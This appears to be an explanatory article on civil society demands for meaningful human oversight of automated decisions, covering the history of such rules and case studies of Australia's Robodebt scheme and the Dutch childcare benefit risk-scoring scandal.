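# Civil society demands for human control over AI in decisions and in work

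## What human oversight means and why civil society groups demand it

Human oversight is the supervision of automated systems by people who can check what a system does and change or stop it. Public agencies, employers, insurers and banks use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan or a treatment, sometimes with hardly any human judgement. Companies also use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they used to pay people to do. Legislators began to worry about automated decisions in the 1970s. Since about 2013, civil society organisations (groups outside government and business, such as trade unions, rights groups, churches and campaign coalitions) have pressed for rules on both developments.

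Civil society groups fear displacement, in which people lose a role because an AI system now performs it. That role may be making decisions about other people or doing paid work. The same organisation often defends both roles, although a rule that protects one may not protect the other.

### Ways to decide a benefit claim

A woman who cleans offices on irregular hours applies for income support. The tax records show more income than she declared, because an employer reported two months' pay in one. If software compares the figures, refuses the claim and sends the letter, the agency has made an automated decision, which is one that software produces with no human judgement or only a token amount. If the software marks the claim as suspect and an official then accepts or refuses it, the agency is using decision support, in which software supplies a score or recommendation and a person formally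 decides. Neither arrangement requires AI. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making too.

A human is "in the loop" when an official must approve each refusal before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when the software refuses claims by itself while an official watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first official to a gate and the second to a switch. If the official is off sick, claims pile up under the first arrangement, but letters go out as usual under the second. A small change of settings can turn one arrangement into the other. On a well-known engineering scale of automation, a computer that acts if a person approves is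 one level below a computer that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux point out that this one step changes the kind of role the person has.

Requiring an official to approve every file may not make claimants safer, because the official can click "approve" without reading any of them. Baum and Laux argue that this rubber-stamping provides no oversight at all, and that a well-prepared official who can intervene, but doesn't have to approve every file, may protect claimants better.

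The EDPS argues that decision support also becomes automated in effect if staff accept a recommendation mainly because a machine made it. Its example is a tool that the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. This suggests that they deferred to it but does not prove it, since officers would also agree with a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would show what they did when it was wrong. The EDPS nevertheless wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is running on its own, and to oversee it accordingly.

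### Information, time, competence and authority

Data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement does not count as oversight. According to the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish authority, an organisation cannot escape the legal limits on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. Together with enough time for the review, these are the four conditions of meaningful human oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, breaks each condition into items an auditor could check.

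The checklist calls for information beyond the result: a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasons in each case, a record tracing the decision back to its grounds, and a figure for how confident the system is. The official handling the cleaner's claim needs to see the two income figures and the month in which they diverge. With only a risk score of 87, the official would know to be suspicious of the claim but not why.

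Time is the easiest condition to measure and probably the easiest to cut. An official who has to check 200 suspect claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, too little to phone an employer. The checklist therefore proposes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

The EDPS uses "competence" to mean knowledge of the field as well as of the software. Someone who didn't know how the benefit rules treat irregular pay would see the double entry as a false declaration. Staff who only see claims with a recommendation attached may lose that knowledge, so the checklist includes periodic tests of how staff decide without the system.

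The task description should state that the official may override the system, and staff should be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal" if they suspect a general fault. Even with formal authority, an official may not override the system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. In some cases, overseers lack even formal authority. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

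An official who lacks any one of the four cannot do the job. The law firm DLA Piper adds independence to the checklist. Even having all four does not guarantee good decisions, and the EDPS itself says that oversight is no "silver bullet". If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the EDPS advises keeping it out of use until it is fixed.

### From a French database to "human-in-command"

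The oldest rule of this kind is in France's data protection law of 1978. Earlier that decade, a news report revealed that the French government planned to link the data it held on citizens through a single identifier, in a system called SAFARI. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how the controversy led to the law. The government's bill restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration, but parliament extended the restriction to private bodies.

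The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour, even in part, on an automated profile of the person. Agencies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them. As Djeffal shows, the legislators were thinking ahead. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, while fully automated decisions were still a distant prospect in France.

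The European Union spread a weaker version in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or otherwise significant effects if the decision rested solely on automated processing that evaluated traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. Contracts and national laws could provide exceptions, with safeguards. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found the right surprisingly weak. A country could leave it to each person to object, so a decision stood if the person didn't, and a successful objection only required the organisation to review its criteria.

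The word "solely" also caused difficulty, because people write every program, so on a strict reading no decision would qualify. Bygrave proposed that the article should cover any decision made in a person's name that nobody actively assessed, which would include the cleaner's refusal if an official signed it without reading it. The same question arises under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive and under which Uber and Ola drivers later went to court.

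The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners rather than lawmakers or officials. The British NGO Article 36, which works on harm from weapons, set out its case in *Killer Robots* (2013). A minister had just promised parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered that this could be lawful. Because the promise of human control left room for both positions, Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act, and those who judged the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36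 put this more bluntly in a 2015 briefing, writing that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase and records that campaigners and some states took it up.

Unions applied the idea to civilian life in 2017 and demanded more. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), in which employers, unions and other civil society organisations advise the EU, adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on 31 May. The Polish version, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), records a vote of 159 to 3 with 14 abstentions, so at most three employers' delegates can have voted against. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the workers' group, called for a "human-in-command" approach, and in the EESC's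 announcement she extended it beyond technical control to "if, when and how AI is used". For the benefit agency, this first raises the question of whether it should use software to look for false declarations at all.

UNI Global Union, a federation that represents more than 20 million service workers, used the same phrase in its *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also published in 2017. The principles state that machines should keep the legal status of tools, and that people should control them and be responsible for them at all times. By 2019 the phrase had entered official documents. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to secure oversight. The demand has continued, and in March 2026 the EESC (2026) adopted a further opinion on AI and algorithmic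 management, the use of software to assign, monitor, score, pay, discipline or dismiss workers.

### Who is asking, and for what

Digital rights groups, such as the Brussels network European Digital Rights, approach human oversight from a background in privacy and data protection. They want to know what a system does and want some systems banned, and they often see a human reviewer as second best.

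Unions want a say before employers introduce AI. UNI Global Union asks for consultation on the development and deployment of AI, a right to an explanation when AI plays a part in hiring, promotion or dismissal, the right to appeal to a human, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Unions do not oppose AI itself. IndustriAll Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from a federation of manufacturing unions, accepts that AI may sustain good industrial jobs in Europe but objects to unaccountable systems, misuse in personnel management and data monopolies.

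Welfare and disability advocates tend to judge a system by whether people get the right money on time and can reach a person when they don't. They would welcome software that automatically paid a disabled person's cleaner, but they object to automated refusals and debts, and to standard forms that leave no room to describe circumstances such as a condition that varies from week to week.

Religious organizations argue from human dignity, and several traditions extend this argument to work. Pope John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) held that the value of work lies primarily in the person who does it, which implies that a replaced worker loses something even if fully compensated. Other groups, such as the Future of Life Institute in the United States, fear that developers will lose control of AI systems more capable than people. They use "oversight" to mean the ability to stop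 such systems or to refrain from building them.

These aims can conflict. A union may settle for having an official process claims that an AI system has scored, because this preserves the job. A welfare group may think this is worse than having no official at all, if the official's signature makes a refusal look carefully considered and therefore harder to challenge.

### Six arguments

Behind the demands lie six arguments, and they rest on different premises.

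Institutions owe a person **a hearing** by someone who can understand her circumstances. The argument is that relevant facts are sometimes missing from the record, that only a person can recognise them, and that the hearing is due even if it changes nothing. When the European Commission first proposed the 1995 rule in 1990, it spoke of a person's interest "in participating in the making of decisions" and objected to decisions based on a "data shadow" alone. Part of this argument can be tested by counting how often a refusal changes after an official listens to the claimant, and whether the new decision survives an appeal. The claim that only a person can recognise the missing facts is harder to defend than it was in 1990, because conversational AI can now record an explanation about a double pay entry and respond to it. Accuracy figures can't settle whether a hearing is due regardless of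 its result. Bygrave suggests that being judged by a machine may in itself insult a person's dignity. Surveys could show how many claimants feel that way, but whether they are right is a moral question.

Officials cite the argument from **errors** most readily, and it is the easiest to test against evidence. It assumes that software makes mistakes a person would notice, that the person looks, and that the changes people make are more often right than wrong. French legislators already accepted in 1977 that human decisions are fallible. A fair test compares how software alone, officials alone and the two together decide the same claims, for which the correct answers are known. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is weak evidence by itself, because a low rate can result from either accurate software or inattentive staff. The EDPS considers it misleading to assume that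 the combination works better. It also warns that software may have no mechanism for handing over an unusual case, so the cleaner's file might never reach an official. Even if it does, the official may accept the software's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence.

The third argument is that **someone must be answerable** for a wrongful refusal, and a machine can neither justify itself nor suffer a penalty. French legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". UNI Global Union wants legal responsibility for a robot always to lie with a person, and Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller dismissed criminal liability for machines as absurd. But the law could hold the agency liable without a human reviewer, so the argument supports human review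 only if a named official makes redress easier. Records of who gave an explanation, who paid and what the agency changed after proven mistakes would show whether this is so. If blame regularly stops at a junior official who could not have altered the system, the reviewer protects the employer from blame. The EDPS plainly has this in mind when it asks that failures lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

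Oversight also **limits the power of employers and states**, because an organisation that needs staff to carry out its decisions depends on their cooperation. Some staff will refuse or delay an unlawful order, or tell a journalist about it. Article 36 made a similar argument about war, that the laws of war draw their force from people who are free to break them and choose not to. Cases where staff resistance stopped a bad policy would support the argument, as would a jump in refusals or dismissals after an employer removed staff from the process. However, officials have a long history of faithfully applying harsh rules, and reviewers whose employer sets their targets are poorly placed to resist.

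**Work gives people income and standing.** The premises are that most adults depend on wages, that a job confers a respect which a transfer payment would not, and that AI will remove jobs faster than the economy creates them. In 2017 nobody knew much about the premise on job losses. UNI Global Union cited research that automated systems could do over half of current work faster and more efficiently, while the forecasts that the EESC reviewed ranged from 5% of jobs lost over twenty years to 100%. Muller expected parts of jobs to disappear more than whole jobs. Employment and pay in the occupations most exposed to AI are direct evidence on this premise. People who lose their jobs but keep their incomes, for example through early retirement, provide a test of the premise about respect. If their health and self-respect don't suffer, only the argument about income remains. The argument is also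 largely separate from the quality of decisions, since the agency might give every claimant an attentive, well-informed official and still dismiss nine in ten caseworkers.

The remaining argument extends the point about staff cooperation to a whole society. Governments have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and employers have needed them to turn up, which is why strikes work. If AI supplies the labour and the revenue, **the public loses its political leverage**, and its formal rights may not last long without it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 treats replacement as a question of power in this sense. The evidence can only be indirect, because no country where almost nobody works has yet held an election. One comparison is with states that live on oil and hardly tax their citizens, but political scientists disagree about whether such states concede less to the public.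 Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and politicians in most democracies still court them for their votes. However, they vote in countries where other people still work.

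## Robodebt in Australia: caseworkers removed from welfare debt decisions

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government claimed money back from people who had received welfare payments. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran until November 2019. The scheme used simple software, not AI, to compare two income figures and divide one of them by a number of fortnights. Caseworkers in the same department had previously done this work, so Robodebt offers a test of the argument that people catch a machine's errors.

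### What compliance officers did before 2015

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the payments office of the Department of Human Services, while employers reported wages to the tax office, often as a single sum for the financial year. The department had matched the two sets of records for years. A mismatch needed explaining, but it did not prove that the department had overpaid anyone.

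A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme under Catherine Holmes. Its overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the old procedure. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

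Robodebt removed all three steps. The department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at their old pace. Instead, it sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not document another answer, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, calculated a debt and added a 10% penalty. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

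The department deliberately kept people out of the process because the expected savings depended on it. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers to the website.

The burden of proof also moved from the department to recipients, who now had to find evidence that they didn't owe a debt, for earnings up to five years old. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved and never saw the letter. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Replying could be just as harmful, because many people went online and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone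 through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

### How averaging creates a debt

The figures in this example are invented. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. While on benefits, she truthfully declares no earnings. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, so she correctly receives the full A$600 each time.

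Her employer reports A$26,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period. The software divides this by 26 to get earnings of A$1,000 for each fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$175 |

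The apparent overpayment is A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. With the penalty, the department demands A$6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing.

Averaging would give the right answer for a person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it. That person's annual total is also A$26,000, so no software could distinguish the two cases from the total alone. Distinguishing them would have required payslips, the employer's pay records or at least the exact dates of employment. If the employer had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, even the averaging formula would have produced no debt, but the tax rules did not require employers to be that precise.

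### The scale of the claims

Legal scholar Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a party document that draws on the Commission's report, gives a lower count of 453,000 people, with debts of A$1.7 billion. Some of these people had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many because the department did not gather the evidence needed to tell.

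In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and Carney puts the total repaid or written off at A$1.751 billion. The scheme was the largest part of a budget package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Greens, the Commission concluded that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

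The government settled a class action over Robodebt in November 2020, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed the settlement in 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. *New robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, says people who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at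 least mid-2028. About 125,000 people stand to be paid, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

### From #NotMyDebt to the Federal Court

Recipients began to publicise wrong debts in December 2016, many under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. The Australian Council of Social Service, the national body for welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that month, explaining the averaging error and objecting that the department was penalising people it might never have reached. Newspapers reported on families who got debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead used the media to attack critics. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government,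 reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Department staff had contributed a good deal to that report, and ministers cited it against critics from then on.

Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal services in social security, told a Senate inquiry that a data match should be only "a starting point which triggers further investigation" by compliance officers (inquiry report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2022). Welfare advocates did not ask the government to stop matching data. In effect, Economic Justice Australia was asking for the procedure that the department had used before 2015.

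Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal once the department had reviewed its own decision. Several tribunal members cancelled debts on the ground that average income does not show what a person earned in any particular fortnight. The department complied in each case but kept averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients rarely learned of them. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, about 400 in all. In 2018 a tribunal ruling that drew on an article by Carney, a former tribunal member, finally prompted officials to consult an outside law firm. The firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, and officials never asked for a final version.

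Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then brought two test cases in the Federal Court. In the first, for Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the case led the department to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, for Deanna Amato. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on averaged data, and on 27 November the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

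Publicity alone had failed to stop the scheme for almost three years. The litigation worked because it forced the government to defend the scheme's legal basis, which neither the press nor the tribunal had been able to make it do.

### What the Royal Commission asked for and what became law

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* records that the Commission, reporting in July 2023, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. A lawyer quoted there took the main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. However, neither of the recommendations on automation in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would require a person to approve a debt before it takes effect. The first asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of each system on the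 department's website, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The second proposes a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected the other, which would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) still listed both recommendations on automation as "ongoing".

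Parliament has changed the appeals system more than the rules for automation. In 2024 it replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose leaders can refer a fault that affects many people to ministers, department heads and an advisory council. The agency must then report within three months on what it has done. The tribunal's first referral, in December 2024, followed a ruling that Services Australia had apparently allocated a recipient's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Officials suspended recovery of similar debts fairly promptly, although the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney considers this a real advance but points out that nothing guarantees an agency will correct the fault, and that the tribunal can refer only faults that come before it.

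From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies if computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the privacy regulator, OAIC, offers guidance. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. But Carney notes that agencies need only disclose that they use such a system, not how it works. A privacy policy that mentioned income matching in 2016 would not have revealed that the department was averaging people's incomes.

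The general framework is still missing. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026, and it has not passed. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that the bill responds to the spread of automation in aged care and disability support. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments, explanations and a public register, prohibit unlawful automation, and make agencies keep a human able to override high-risk systems. The Ombudsman would audit them. Given how the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation went, the value of those audits would depend heavily on whether the office could get honest answers.

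The government has also not restored the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, as the Australian Greens complain in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*. Without a limit, the agency can still ask people about pay from so long ago that neither they nor their employers have records.

### What a caseworker would have prevented

An officer with the old powers would have caught the error in the example above, since the employer's pay records would show that the job ended halfway through the year. Officers could review only about 20,000 files a year, which also limited the harm. Most mismatches therefore went unexamined and some real overpayments went unrecovered, which was the government's case for automation. The Commission doubted that much was left to recover, because officers had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies.

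Officers without those powers would have made little difference. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure if the recipient did not respond, so the result was the same. After the online system broke down, the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, but it kept averaging income until November 2019. IDM reports that one Centrelink employee tried to warn the head of the department. The Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to be heard, but a caseworker who saw the problem in 2017 could at most have helped the person on the phone.

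Basing a debt on averaged income alone was unlawful, whether an officer or a computer did it. In the Solicitor-General's view, an average could help prove a debt only if other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. Officers used to collect such evidence. This partly supports the campaigners, because an investigation might have found the evidence needed to make an averaged debt lawful, or shown that there was no debt. An official's signature alone would not have made the debt lawful.

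Officers had not always met this standard. Scott Morrison, who approved the plan as social services minister and later became prime minister, stresses that averaging was a longstanding practice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that the anti-corruption commission's evidence supports this. The Royal Commission accepted that officers had averaged before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income. If officers ever averaged without agreement or other evidence, the resulting debts had the same flaw on a smaller scale.

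Caseworkers could not have corrected what happened higher up, where people controlled Robodebt throughout and some of them concealed its legal problems to keep it going. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) summarises its findings that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials while the cabinet submission was being prepared and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, and found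 too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

Better data could now prevent the averaging error without any caseworker. Australian employers report wages to the tax office each payday through Single Touch Payroll, and the tax office shares these data with Services Australia. Software that used the actual pay dates would find no debt in the example. A recipient would still need a person's help if her employer had entered the wrong date, or if she did owe the money and couldn't repay it.

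## Dutch benefit fraud scoring: officials who could not see the reasons for a score

The Dutch agency that pays childcare benefit used software to pick out risky applications, but a member of staff then looked at each one and decided it, a step that Robodebt had removed. Even so, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

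### How the model ranked applications

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for low-income households and a third for those on high incomes. The state pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, so families that received too much must repay the excess. The benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, wanted to catch mistakes before such debts built up. It was also under political pressure over fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

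From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran its "risk classification model" every month, just before payments went out. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry, describes the procedure. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model used these examples to set a weight for each of several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and daycare. It combined the weights into a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

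The agency approved low-scoring applications automatically. Officials checked the riskiest by hand, in principle starting with all those scoring above 0.8 and then taking the next highest, according to the Dutch data protection authority's *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model therefore supported officials' decisions about the highest-scoring families, while decisions about everyone else were automated.

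One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. People with a second nationality counted as Dutch. The agency included the indicator because of the Bulgarian case and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners. The indicator alone could not put an application at the top of the ranking. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Another indicator measured the age of the applicant's citizen service number to show how long the person had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged that this indicator was also linked to nationality. Deleting the nationality field would not have been enough to stop the model from singling out recent immigrants.

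### What the reviewing official could not see

The officials who checked the selected applications did not know why the model had picked each one or what score it had received. Of the four conditions of meaningful oversight, information was most obviously missing. An official who knew that a long journey to daycare had raised the score could have confirmed the address and stopped there. One who knew that foreign nationality had raised it could have objected. Instead, officials checked the whole application against the legal requirements, and a check that broad will often find some problem.

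One argument for hiding a score is that officials can't defer to a number they haven't seen. These officials do seem to have judged the selected applications for themselves, since they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them and found no reason to cut it in the rest. But each official saw only single files, without the reasons for their selection, so none of them could notice that the selection was skewed. The ministry admitted in 2021 that the agency had not properly examined the model's results as a whole until late 2019.

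Officials could approve a payment, but they also lacked the power families most needed them to have, which was to excuse a harmless mistake. The agency applied the law strictly until the end of 2019, and the law had no hardship clause. The EDPS counts knowledge of the software as part of competence, but officials could hardly gain that knowledge from files that left out the indicators.

It is harder to judge whether officials had enough time to review each file. The agency matched the number of selected files to the staff available, which should have helped. But Amnesty International reports that the agency's fraud detection had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave staff a reason to find against families.

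### How a small mistake became a large debt

When an application was selected for review, the first effect was a delay in payment. A new applicant could wait several months for money, while a family already on the benefit kept its old amount but did not get any increase it had applied for. The official usually asked for documents, and could wrongly cut or stop the benefit if the family did not send them or the agency failed to record them properly.

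The law required officials to send a reminder and wait for a deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports the agency's later review of 2,400 old files, including a sample of 100 cases in which officials had stopped childcare benefit after the model selected the application. In 88 of these cases the family had not replied in full, and officials had sent a reminder in only six of the 88. As in Robodebt, failing to reply fully counted against the family. In almost all the letters in the wider childcare sample, the agency clearly stated which documents it needed. Amnesty International complains that parents who later asked what was wrong with their evidence often got no answer.

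The largest debts came from the agency's "all or nothing" rule. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should pay the remaining €1,200 but pay only €1,000. A proportionate rule would reimburse 90% of the €11,800 actually paid, and the family would have to repay €180. Under the "all or nothing" rule, the family would have to repay the full €10,800. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

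Amnesty International, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry, reports that if the agency had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking what they had intended. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. The poorest families tended to owe the most because they had received the most. Some parents lost their homes, and the strain broke up marriages. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received compensation of €30,000 or more.

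*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, blamed several institutions. Cabinet and parliament had passed inflexible legislation. The tax authority had acted against whole groups of parents at once, accepting the risk that some were law-abiding. The administrative courts had upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019 and, in the committee's view, had been harsher than the law prescribed. Parliament had excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the committee's remit, so the committee's findings concern laws, ministers, officials and judges rather than the model.

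### How much of the harm came from the model

The agency's file study helps to separate the model's selections from the treatment that followed. It compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that reached officials by other routes, such as a check on families who received large amounts. Officials treated the two groups much alike. In the childcare sample, excluding people chosen because they were known victims, the government had recognised as victims of the scandal 146 of the 500 people the model selected and 145 of the 500 in the comparison group. However, officials more often marked the model's selections for manual checks of every future change, in 233 of 600 childcare cases compared with 186 of 600 in the other group.

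The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors validated the method and results. Its staff did not judge whether individual decisions had been correct. They also compared selected families only with other selected families, and unselected families would not have faced a check at that stage. The model helped determine which families officials treated harshly, though it probably did not make the officials harsher.

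The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful because the agency could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory because the unequal treatment had no objective justification. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely as others to be checked in some way, and that the gap was wider for certain types of check, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

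Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Most victims probably never had a high score. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefit. The government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims, a small part of the tens of thousands affected.

Amnesty International asked the government to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity data, and proxies for them, in risk scoring for fraud detection, and to stop using opaque systems in such high-risk areas. It also called for a public register of government algorithms, binding human rights assessments, independent oversight, and compensation for the discrimination itself. It said people should get an explanation of a decision "regardless of the level of human involvement". None of the eight demands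 in its summary is for a human reviewer, since the system already had one.

The agency abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. The agency still says it cannot check every application by hand, and by December 2024 it was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit. It says officials must always review the applications such a model selects, but officials also reviewed the applications the old model selected from 2013 to 2019.

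### SyRI and the Hague court

The Dutch government also had a separate system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from different public bodies and searched them for people who matched a risk profile. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that it then listed these people for further investigation. SyRI could flag people simply because their records fitted a pattern, whereas the childcare parents came under suspicion through a benefit they had applied for.

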